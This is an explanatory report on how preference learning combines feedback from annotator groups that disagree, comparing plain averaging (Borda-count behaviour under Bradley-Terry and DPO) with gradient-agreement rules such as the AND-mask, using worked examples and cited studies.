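# Training on Feedback from Disagreeing Groups by Updating Only Where Their Gradients Agree

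## How preference learning combines feedback from different groups

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to fit people's judgments of its output. A feedback provider (usually called an "annotator") reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train the model to produce responses like the chosen ones more often. ChatGPT and Claude both went through a version of this training.

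Feedback providers disagree, and some of their disagreements follow differences in country, politics or taste. The usual procedure pools everyone's choices and, in effect, averages them. Gradient-level consensus methods instead compute a separate training signal for each group and change the model only, or mainly, where the signals agree. Judging whether this is an improvement requires knowing what the ordinary average does, which isn't obvious.

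### From a comparison to a gradient

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and assumes that a person picks response a over response b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

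A reward model is a neural network that produces these scores. Developers fit it by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. The loss is close to zero when the network scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and it grows when the network ranks them in the wrong order. In the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second step trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the language model before preference learning.

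Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the second step. They showed that the language model's own probabilities can play the part of the scores. In direct preference optimization (DPO) the implicit reward of a response y is

β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the current model gives to y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. A response that has become twice as likely as it used to be has an implicit reward of 0.69β. DPO puts this quantity into the same Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on it directly.

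Either way, training proceeds by gradient steps. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each model parameter. With the signs reversed, the numbers show how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. For example, +0.4 means raising a parameter, and −0.02 means lowering it slightly. A group's gradient is the gradient computed from that group's comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that each comparison in DPO contributes an update that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is multiplied by a weight that is near 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response and near 0 when it is much higher for the chosen one.

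The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the reward simply adds up features of a response, each multiplied by a parameter. One comparison then contributes

(1 − σ(lead of the chosen response)) × (features of the chosen response − features of the rejected one).

Suppose the chosen response is one unit more accurate and half a unit blunter than the rejected one, and the model so far gives the two equal scores. The weight is one half, so the desired change is +0.5 on accuracy and +0.25 on bluntness. The formula doesn't include how strongly the person felt, so a mild preference and outrage produce the same desired change from a single comparison, though outrage will produce more consistent choices over many comparisons.

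### Averaging separate updates

Gradients are most naturally separated by group in federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google as a way to learn from data that stays on people's phones. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it for a few steps on local data and sends back the changed parameters. The server then averages these, usually giving more weight to participants with more data. Participants can also represent whole countries. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, treated each country in an international opinion survey as one participant. Their groups sent the server reward scores instead of parameter changes, but the server still needed a method for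 combining them. The researchers warn that averaging may mask the needs of particular groups.

In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 participants with fixed preferences for elementary or PhD-level explanations and for a humorous or plain style, which made four groups. When each group had ten participants, the averaged reward model agreed with participants' choices 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. No single model could have done much better, because participants were evenly split on every pair of responses.

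The researchers then gave the two "elementary" groups 15 participants each and the two "PhD" groups five each. Overall accuracy rose to 61.8%, but it was about 98% for the elementary-and-humorous group and about 10% for the PhD-and-plain group. The averaged model had more or less become one that followed the majority's preference wherever a majority existed and guessed elsewhere. Such a model would score about 62.5% overall.

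The averaged model retained some useful learning despite the cancellation. When each participant in the balanced experiment fine-tuned it on their own choices, ten steps were enough to reach 93%. Kim and colleagues explain this by dividing preference learning into two parts. Every group needs to learn what distinguishes two responses, so averaging reinforces that part, but it cancels what the model learns about which response is better because the groups disagree on that. In the unbalanced experiment, ten steps achieved nothing at first, but doubling the length of the shared training largely fixed this.

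It is less clear how much of this applies to human groups, because the simulated groups had exactly opposite tastes, which is rare among people. On a dataset of Reddit summaries with 34 real annotators, the averaged model started at about 61%, and personal fine-tuning raised this only to 63%.

### What the average rewards

Opposed groups of known size are the easy case, but most preference datasets don't record which group each judgment came from. Training on them settles disagreements by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule for RLHF as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended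 the result to DPO. Ranking responses by Borda count does not, in general, give the same order as ranking them by average reward across people.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ranking responses by their Bradley-Terry scores gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, in the ideal case of unlimited data and a separate score for each response. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to one response's score equals, up to a constant, that response's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate, both averaged over its rivals. At the minimum the slope is zero, so the two rates are equal. The actual rate is the Borda count, and the predicted rate rises whenever the score rises, so responses with higher scores also have higher Borda counts.

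Shirali and colleagues illustrate the gap with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. The rewards below come from their example, and the last column follows from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Summary | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Average reward | Average chance of beating another length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
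| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but narrowly the highest Borda count, so DPO ranks it first. Two of the three readers have a strong favourite, but a four-point lead wins a comparison only slightly more often than a three-point lead, so the Borda count reflects little of that strength.

One argument for this behaviour, from Halpern and colleagues, is that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over strongly supported ones and ranks polarizing responses lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also show that the two rankings coincide when differences between people act like the same kind of noise on every response. Averaging therefore already favours compromise to some extent, even without a consensus rule.

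But the compromise can fail the people with most at stake. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of a population slightly prefers response 2 (reward 1) to response 1 (reward 0.5), while the other 10% finds response 2 offensive (reward −10) and gives response 1 the same 0.5. Response 1 has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but about 56% of individual choices go to response 2, and DPO ranks it first. Borda reduces to majority rule when there are only two responses.

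A better loss function cannot fix this without more information. A population in which everybody preferred response 2 by 0.24 points would also choose it 56% of the time, and no algorithm can tell the two populations apart from anonymous choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues prove general versions of this impossibility. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose also recording how long people take to decide, since stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons by the same user.

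Another problem with Borda counts is that they depend on which alternatives the developers happened to sample. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options to 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking, even though opinions stayed the same.

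Shirali and colleagues also prove that a suitably scaled DPO loss recovers the average reward if every type of person labels every pair and training uses only the pairs on which they all agree. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that one person picks a over b are e raised to the difference between the rewards that person assigns to a and b. The odds of a unanimous verdict for a rather than b are the product of the individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of those differences. This preserves information about how strongly people prefer one option, which individual choices lose.

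Training only on labels that the whole panel agrees on can mean discarding most of the data. In the offensive-response example, a panel of nine people from the majority and one from the minority would agree about once in 6,400 attempts, and when it did, it would pick the inoffensive response about 400 times as often as the other. Shirali and colleagues show that with more than three types of people, every consistent loss of this direct kind has to discard the disputed pairs. In a test with three simulated types and an eight-billion-parameter language model, training on agreed labels raised the reward model's match with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

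Acting only on agreement is therefore provably right in at least one setting, that of agreement on labels among people whose choices contain exactly the kind of noise that Bradley-Terry assumes. This result does not directly apply to agreement between gradients, because each gradient combines the effects of many labels on shared parameters.

### Five groups and three features

In a small example, five groups, A to E, jointly train a reward with three features, each with one parameter: factual accuracy, bluntness, and avoidance of a term that only group E finds insulting. Each group computes its desired parameter changes from its own comparisons, and the server weights the groups equally.

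| Group | Factual accuracy | Bluntness | Avoiding the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| E | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.178 |

Every group wants more accuracy, and the average delivers it. Groups A to D favor more bluntness and E favors less, so the model becomes blunter, at roughly half the pace that A to D would have set on their own. Groups A to D barely care about the term in the third column. Their entries are tiny and split two against two, so practically all of the 0.178 comes from E. Plain averaging protects a minority here because a group with a large entry can outweigh four groups with entries near zero.

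Weighting the groups equally affects that outcome. If the server had weighted groups by their number of comparisons, and E had supplied 5% of them with the other four sharing the rest equally, the average for the term would have dropped to about 0.04 and the average for bluntness would have risen to 0.26. Before any gradient is computed, someone decides whether E counts as a fifth or a twentieth of the population.

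The average responds just as much to a group that lies. In a federated system, E sends the server a list of numbers, and plain averaging doesn't check them. If E reported −5 for bluntness instead of −0.5, the average would fall from 0.14 to −0.76, and the model would become less blunt against the wishes of four of the five groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that even ordinary annotators, not just hostile outsiders, can gain by misstating their preferences under the Borda count.

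Using the median instead of the average, or a mask that updates a parameter only if enough groups agree on its direction, would limit one group's influence. Either change might also remove the protection E has in the third column, because a server that receives only numbers can't easily distinguish E's honest 0.9 from an attack. Would acting only on agreement make the model safer from manipulation, fairer to the people who supply the feedback, or neither?

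## Deciding what disagreement means and who counts as a group

Whether a consensus method should hold back the change that only group E wants depends on why the other four groups didn't ask for it. They may have considered the term and found it harmless, or they may never have heard of it. E's annotators may also have been careless. The table of gradients would be the same in each case, so developers have to decide what disagreement means and whose feedback to pool before they compute anything.

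### What annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who can't judge every response themselves. In the evidence model, they supply information the designers lack, either about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the authority model, they act as a "mini-legislature", a representative sample of the public whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

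Coyne applies the models to recruitment, instructions, quality checks and aggregation. Coyne doesn't discuss gradients, but the consequences for a consensus rule are fairly clear.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. With that goal, disagreement is noise around a single target, and a consensus rule is a reasonable way to reduce it. But the designers can also settle disputed cases themselves.

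The rule is more useful when annotators give evidence about facts. Suppose five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. A simple majority is right in 84% of cases. At least four of them agree in 56% of cases, and when they do, they are right 94% of the time. Acting only on agreement therefore improves accuracy but leaves more cases undecided. However, this assumes that everyone is equally well placed to know. Coyne points out that often only people in a particular situation can foresee how something will harm them. Four groups that have never heard a term don't provide four independent pieces of evidence that it is harmless.

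If the designers want to know a community's views, the estimate should reflect how opinion is split. When 60% of people find a word offensive, the right estimate is 60%. A rule that makes no update when groups disagree leaves the reference model's behavior in place, which may correspond to any percentage.

Under the authority model, a consensus rule amounts to a supermajority requirement. Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, partly because people who lose one vote can win others. A supermajority requirement protects groups from being outvoted, but it also protects the status quo, which here is a reference model that nobody voted for.

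Coyne recommends choosing a model for each kind of question: the evidence model for factual accuracy, mostly the extension model for style, the evidence model for offensiveness (with judgments as evidence about community views), and the authority model for political controversies. The three columns of the five-group example would then need three different treatments. An ordinary comparison can't separate them, because one choice between two responses mixes accuracy, tone and offense. Coyne proposes collecting a separate judgment for each quality, which costs more.

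Coyne also warns against "self-defeat", where one part of a training pipeline undermines another. This would clearly happen if developers recruited annotators for the variety of harms they can recognize, then trained only on the harms that all the annotators recognize.

### Why annotators disagree

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been available only as combined labels. Each pair of responses was judged by four annotators in MultiPref and by three to five in HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all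 MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
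| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Errors cause some disagreement, but taste and unclear prompts cause more. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response the model said it was a server, and in the other it printed a command prompt. Neither response is wrong, and the best solution might be a clearer prompt.

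Some apparent disagreements may disappear when annotators don't have to choose just one response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority acceptance. They illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. Two answers are defensible: 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. If one group picks 1957 and another picks 1963, their gradients conflict on that comparison even if both groups would accept either answer.

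Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced two or more majority-approved answers for about 80% of prompts, close to the 79% observed. The written reasons are better evidence that people had coherent grounds for accepting several answers.

A pooled reward model doesn't retain this information. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response scored up to 0.65. Developers who want to act on disagreement therefore need to keep the individual labels.

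### Filtering errors or counting dissent

The first argument for filtering is that people's own judgments are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect roughly that rate if people picked their usual favorite 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then disagree on about a third of pairs.

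*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives more extreme examples. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 out of 100, and gave a reworded version of it 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Counting such answers as minority views would give weight to opinions that nobody holds. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorize mistaken labels, and estimates that nearly half the labels in some public preference data are mistaken.

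Careless answers may not cancel out, so more data may not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the annotators of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, at the median of a measure of inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they list 17 flips when only consistent annotators voted and 11 when only inconsistent ones did. The 18.6% may include both sets of flips, in which case filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped about 11%. They didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model.

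The same experiment also supports leaving dissenters in, because removing half the annotators made the standard of harm stricter, which changed the values in the data as well as its quality. The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme can therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all as equally harmful.

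Low agreement can also conceal groups that agree internally. In one dataset of annotated tweets, documented in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), overall agreement was low (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet many demographic groups agreed closely among themselves and differed from the majority. Removing outliers from such data would exclude entire communities. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that preserving legitimate differences is an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model's performance. They still want to eliminate real mistakes, such as misread instructions and misplaced clicks.

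Labels alone often can't separate the two. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives an example in which an attentive user prefers one kind of response 60% of the time. Another user always prefers it but is attentive only 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. Both choose it 60% of the time (for the second, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6).

Repeating questions identifies annotators who answer at random, but not those who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from how the designers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

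Pooling feedback from a large group mostly cancels random slips in the group's gradient, so disagreement between large groups is more likely to reflect different views or different readings of the question. A consensus rule therefore mostly filters out opinions when groups are large, but also filters out a good deal of noise when they are small.

### Choosing the groups

The choice of groups alone can decide the outcome. Suppose that in each of five countries 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and that each person contributes +1 or −1 to a parameter controlling brevity. If we group them by country, each group's average gradient is +0.2, so the groups agree and the model learns to be brief. If we group the same people by taste, the two groups have gradients of +1 and −1, so a rule that requires agreement makes no update. Both calculations are correct, but grouping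 by country only protects countries from each other, while grouping by taste protects the people who like long answers.

Sometimes the available data leave little choice about how to define groups. *MixDPO* (2026) compares three preference datasets. PRISM includes demographic details for over 1,500 annotators, and Community Alignment covers 3,196 annotators from several cultures and languages. Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data come from about 115 people, but the release doesn't show who made which judgment, so nobody can group the labels by person or country.

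Countries are a common choice of group. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten language models' answers to value questions with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For predicting how closely the models matched a person's answers, the person's country was about as useful as 15 other characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Using country together with the other characteristics gave the best predictions. The study measured how far people's answers were from the models' answers, not from each other's, so it is only indirect evidence that countries make good groups.

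Demographic categories explain disagreement better on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that gender, race, age and politics influence judgments on socially charged tasks such as detecting hate speech, but don't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging sentiment. Even on a charged task, demographics may be of little help in predicting an individual's judgments. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added demographic information to a model that predicted individual annotators' judgments of toxic content, and found no significant improvement.

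Treating every annotator as a group avoids these assumptions, but most annotators provide too few labels for this. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Majority Voting* that in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, the number of examples per annotator ranges from 3 to about 4,800. They propose clustering annotators by how often each pair agrees on items both have labeled, which requires no demographic data. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, this method generally predicted labels better than majority voting or modeling each annotator separately.

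Their method sets the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who labeled any one item. This is convenient, but it reflects the labeling budget rather than how many distinct points of view exist. The number of clusters matters a great deal for a consensus rule, since splitting one cluster in two gives it an extra vote.

### Finding clusters in rankings

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for clusters without data on who provided the feedback. It sorts rankings of responses rather than the people who gave them, and uses gradients only to save computation.

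It builds on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The probability that a response comes first is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all the candidates. The winner then drops out, and the same formula gives the probability of each response coming second, and so on. MoPLEx learns separate scores for each cluster, using an adapter (a small set of additional parameters) for each one on top of a shared language model. Training alternates between two steps:

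1. Calculate how well each cluster's scores explain each ranking, and from this the probability that the ranking belongs to each cluster.
2. Retrain each adapter, giving each ranking a weight equal to its probability of belonging to that cluster.

Scoring every response for every cluster takes a lot of compute, so MoPLEx scores a few responses exactly and estimates the rest using gradients that measure how the score changes with the model's input. These differ from group gradients, which describe changes to the model's parameters. Replacing the estimates with exact scores changed ranking accuracy only slightly, from 75.0% to 75.6%.

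Pairwise comparisons, the usual form of preference data, aren't enough to find the clusters. Suppose half of a population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. Comparisons would show an even split on A against B and on C against D. The results would be the same if the two halves ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Anonymous comparisons don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

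Li and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses can't identify k clusters in general. They work around this by generating extra responses and assuming these belong at the bottom of each ranking. Developers who know which person made each choice can instead look at how the same person judged two pairs of responses.

MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right cluster on a dataset that ranks responses by four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. Methods based on Bradley-Terry assigned about 27% correctly. On comparisons from 12 persona profiles that differed in age, sex and race, MoPLEx reached 57.1%, and the other methods reached 18–20%.

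These are large improvements, but the first test separated criteria rather than people, and the number of clusters was known in both tests. An accuracy of 57% also means that more than 40% of comparisons would go into the wrong group's gradient. Mixing groups makes them look more alike than they are, so a consensus rule could allow updates that the real groups disagree about. Since MoPLEx trains an adapter for each cluster, developers could also use it to serve the clusters separately.

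*GAW-PO* (2026) clusters the parameter gradients of preferred responses rather than those of annotators. Using four clusters raised the average benchmark score from 47.82 to 47.94, and using two lowered it. These results are very weak evidence that such clusters capture meaningful differences in what people want.

### Divided groups and small groups

A group's gradient can hide a dispute inside the group. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. If the respondents were pooled into one national group, their feedback on this question would produce a gradient close to zero, as it would if they had no preference. The result of a rule that uses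 only the gradient's sign would then depend on which few extra people happened to take part.

Clustering annotators doesn't guarantee that the members of a group agree, either. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), dividing Spanish-language annotators into two clusters scored best on a standard measure of cluster quality, but one cluster contained people who labeled anywhere from 7% to 89% of texts as sexist. The researchers chose three clusters instead, which reduced the average gap between an annotator's rate and the cluster's from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points.

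Small groups cause the opposite problem, because they can appear to disagree when they don't. In the five-country example, 60% of people in every country prefer short answers. With only 25 labels per country, each from a different person, each country's sample has a 15% chance of favoring long answers. All five samples would favor short answers only 43% of the time, so a rule requiring unanimity would usually block a change that most people in every country support. With 101 labels per country, all five samples would favor short answers about 90% of the time.

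Detecting an annotator's consistent habits also takes many labels. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a classifier correctly identified the annotator 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Learning how much to trust each annotator would take a similar amount of evidence.

Developers can check for both problems by randomly dividing each group's annotators into halves and comparing the two gradients. If the gradients often point in different directions on a parameter, the group either has too few labels or has no clear shared preference. More labels will fix the first problem but not the second.

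## Updating only the parameters on which groups agree

Once each group has a reasonably stable gradient, the simplest consensus method compares only the signs of the groups' gradients. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method as the AND-mask, to help image classifiers and game-playing agents handle unfamiliar data. Its groups, called environments, were sources of data such as single photographs or game levels, but the arithmetic is the same when each group is a set of annotators.

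With d groups and an agreement threshold τ between 0 and 1, a training step goes like this:

1. Compute each group's desired change for every parameter.
2. For each parameter, count +1 for every group that wants to raise it and −1 for every group that wants to lower it, and add these up.
3. If the total, ignoring its sign, is at least τd, change the parameter by the average of the groups' desired changes. Otherwise leave it alone.

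With a threshold of τ, at least t = d(τ + 1)/2 of the d groups must agree on the sign of a parameter's gradient. The computer can process the groups one at a time and keep two running totals for each parameter, one of the gradients and one of their signs, so it never has to store every group's gradient at once.

For the five groups A to E, the rule gives these updates:

| τ | Groups that must agree | Factual accuracy | Bluntness | Avoiding the term |
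|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.178 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

At least three of the five groups always agree on the direction of an update, so τ = 0.2 amounts to plain averaging. Changing τ has an effect only when it changes how many groups must agree. For example, 0.3 and 0.5 both require at least four.

E's strongest concern has no effect at either of the higher settings, because B's −0.02 and D's −0.01 each count as much as E's 0.9. The report later discusses how this affects minorities in general.

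The result also depends on how developers draw the groups. Suppose they divide E into three groups with identical gradients. There are now seven groups, and at τ = 0.6 six of them must agree. Only four want more bluntness, so the model stops becoming blunter. Five want to avoid the term, which is still one too few. E's members can now block a change that the other four groups want, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

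### Why agreement might be informative

Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR, because a large change wanted by any one group shows up in the average whether or not the other groups want it. They wanted a method closer to a logical AND, which keeps a change only if every group supports it.

Their illustration is a pair of second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has marked the solutions with arrows in one book and with handwritten notes in the other. A reader can solve the puzzles in both books by following the arrows and notes, but only a reader who learns to play chess can solve those in a third book. Learning chess is worthwhile because it helps with both books, while each shortcut helps with only one.

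They make this precise with a score called invariant learning consistency. A trained model's inconsistency is the largest gap that can open between any two groups' losses when its parameters change in a way that keeps one of those losses within a small tolerance ε of its original value. A training method's consistency is minus the average inconsistency of the models it produces from random starting points. For example, suppose both groups' losses are zero at the solution, but along some direction one group's loss curves upward 20 times as sharply as the other's. A change that raises the second group's loss by ε then raises the first's by 20ε, so the solution is easy to vary for the second group but not for the first.

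In a simplified case, following the geometric mean of the groups' gradients instead of the ordinary mean favors consistent solutions. For each parameter, the geometric mean multiplies the d groups' gradient entries and takes the d-th root, so one small entry pulls it down. But it has no sensible value when the signs differ, and a zero entry from one group would stop all learning on that parameter. Adam, the most common optimizer, would also largely discard the exact size of the geometric mean. The researchers therefore kept the ordinary mean and used the signs only to decide which parameters to update.

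The chess example assumes that one skill solves every book. Accuracy is plausibly such a skill in the five-group example. But E's objection to the term isn't a shortcut, and its absence from the other groups' gradients is weak evidence about whether the model should respect it.

Parascandolo and colleagues prove two results about the AND-mask, the first of which concerns convergence. If the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough, each step lowers the average loss by at least half the learning rate times the squared length of the masked gradient. The loss can't fall below zero, so these reductions can't add up to more than the starting loss. After k steps, at least one masked gradient must therefore have had a squared length of at most 2 × (starting loss) / (learning rate × k). As training continues, the agreed changes shrink toward zero. This may happen at a good model, but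 it also happens wherever the groups disagree about every parameter.

They also consider pure noise, where the groups' gradient entries are independent random numbers centered on zero and there is nothing to learn. Averaging d groups shrinks the squared length of the update in proportion to 1/d, while the AND-mask, with any fixed threshold above one half, shrinks it exponentially in d.

The mask filters out chance agreement well with dozens of groups but much less well with five. Five random signs all match once in 16 tries, so in a model with eight billion parameters, requiring all five groups to agree would still let through about 500 million updates by pure coincidence. The entries that pass also have larger averages than usual. Under the same assumptions, the masked update keeps about 47% of the length of the plain average when all five groups must agree, and 83% when four must. With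 ten groups, it keeps 11% when all must agree.

### Who gains and who can block

Unanimity has one attractive property. For a small step, a group's loss falls by approximately the learning rate times the sum, over all parameters, of

(the change the group wants) × (the change the model gets).

At τ = 1, training changes a parameter only if every group's gradient entry has the same sign. The average then has that sign too, so its product with each group's entry is positive. Parameters that don't change contribute zero. The sum over all parameters therefore can't be negative for any group, and a small enough step helps each group or leaves it unchanged.

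The sums for the five groups look like this:

| Group | Plain average | τ = 0.6 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.224 | 0.228 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.178 | 0.176 | 0.120 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.160 |
| E | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.160 |

No group loses when updating a parameter requires unanimous agreement, but every group would have gained more from plain averaging at the same learning rate. Lowering the agreement threshold to 0.6 gives groups A to D almost the same gains as averaging, but cuts group E's gain by nearly two thirds.

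When τ is below 1, a step can make a group worse off. Suppose E's entry for accuracy were 0.1 instead of 0.4. The average for accuracy would be 0.34, and E's sum at τ = 0.6 would be 0.1 × 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.14 = −0.036, so the step would make E worse off.

Even at τ = 1, the guarantee covers only a group's average loss on the comparisons used in that step. The update may make the model worse for members who disagree with their own group, and a large step can overshoot and make it worse for everyone.

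The threshold τ determines how many groups it takes to block a change. If t of d groups must agree, then d − t + 1 opponents can block the change, and any smaller number is overridden. With five groups, a single group can block a change at τ = 1, while at τ = 0.6 it takes two. With 20 groups and τ = 0.6, 16 must agree, so it takes five to block a change.

Indifference can also block a change. If a word occurs in only one group's language, the other four groups have gradient entries of exactly zero for its input embedding, the list of parameters that represents the word inside the model. The total is then 1, so any τ above 0.2 prevents the update even though no group objects to it.

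A single group can inflate a kept update, because the update is still the plain average and the threshold doesn't limit its size. If E reported 4 for accuracy instead of 0.4, the change would rise from 0.40 to 1.12 at any threshold. At τ = 0.6, a group can also reverse an update. In the earlier case where E falsely reports −5 for bluntness, the other four groups still agree, so the parameter passes the test, but E's report makes the average negative and the model becomes less blunt. A developer could prevent this by also requiring the average to have the majority's sign. A later section covers defenses against attackers, including voting with signs alone, which ignores size.

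The result also depends on how the model is parameterized. Suppose one group wants to change two parameters by (3, −1) and another by (−1, 3). They disagree about both, so the AND-mask makes no update. The same model can also be described by the sum and the difference of the two parameters, each divided by √2. The groups then want changes of (1.41, 2.83) and (1.41, −2.83). They agree about the sum, and the mask keeps the entire average update. Plain averaging moves the model to the same place in both descriptions. The angle between the two gradients is also the same in both, which is one reason to compare whole gradients instead of single parameters.

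The same neural network can be described with different sets of parameters, and none matches human values more naturally than the others. In a real language model, no single parameter stands for bluntness, for example. So groups that agree on 70% of the parameters don't necessarily agree on 70% of what they care about.

### How many labels agreement requires

As the 60–40 split over brevity showed, groups with the same views can have different signs by chance. How often this happens depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average desired change divided by its standard deviation across labels. Averaging n labels multiplies the ratio by √n. In the brevity example, the ratio was about 0.2 per label. Most parameters of a large model are probably less connected to any particular preference, so 0.1 is a reasonable value for illustration.

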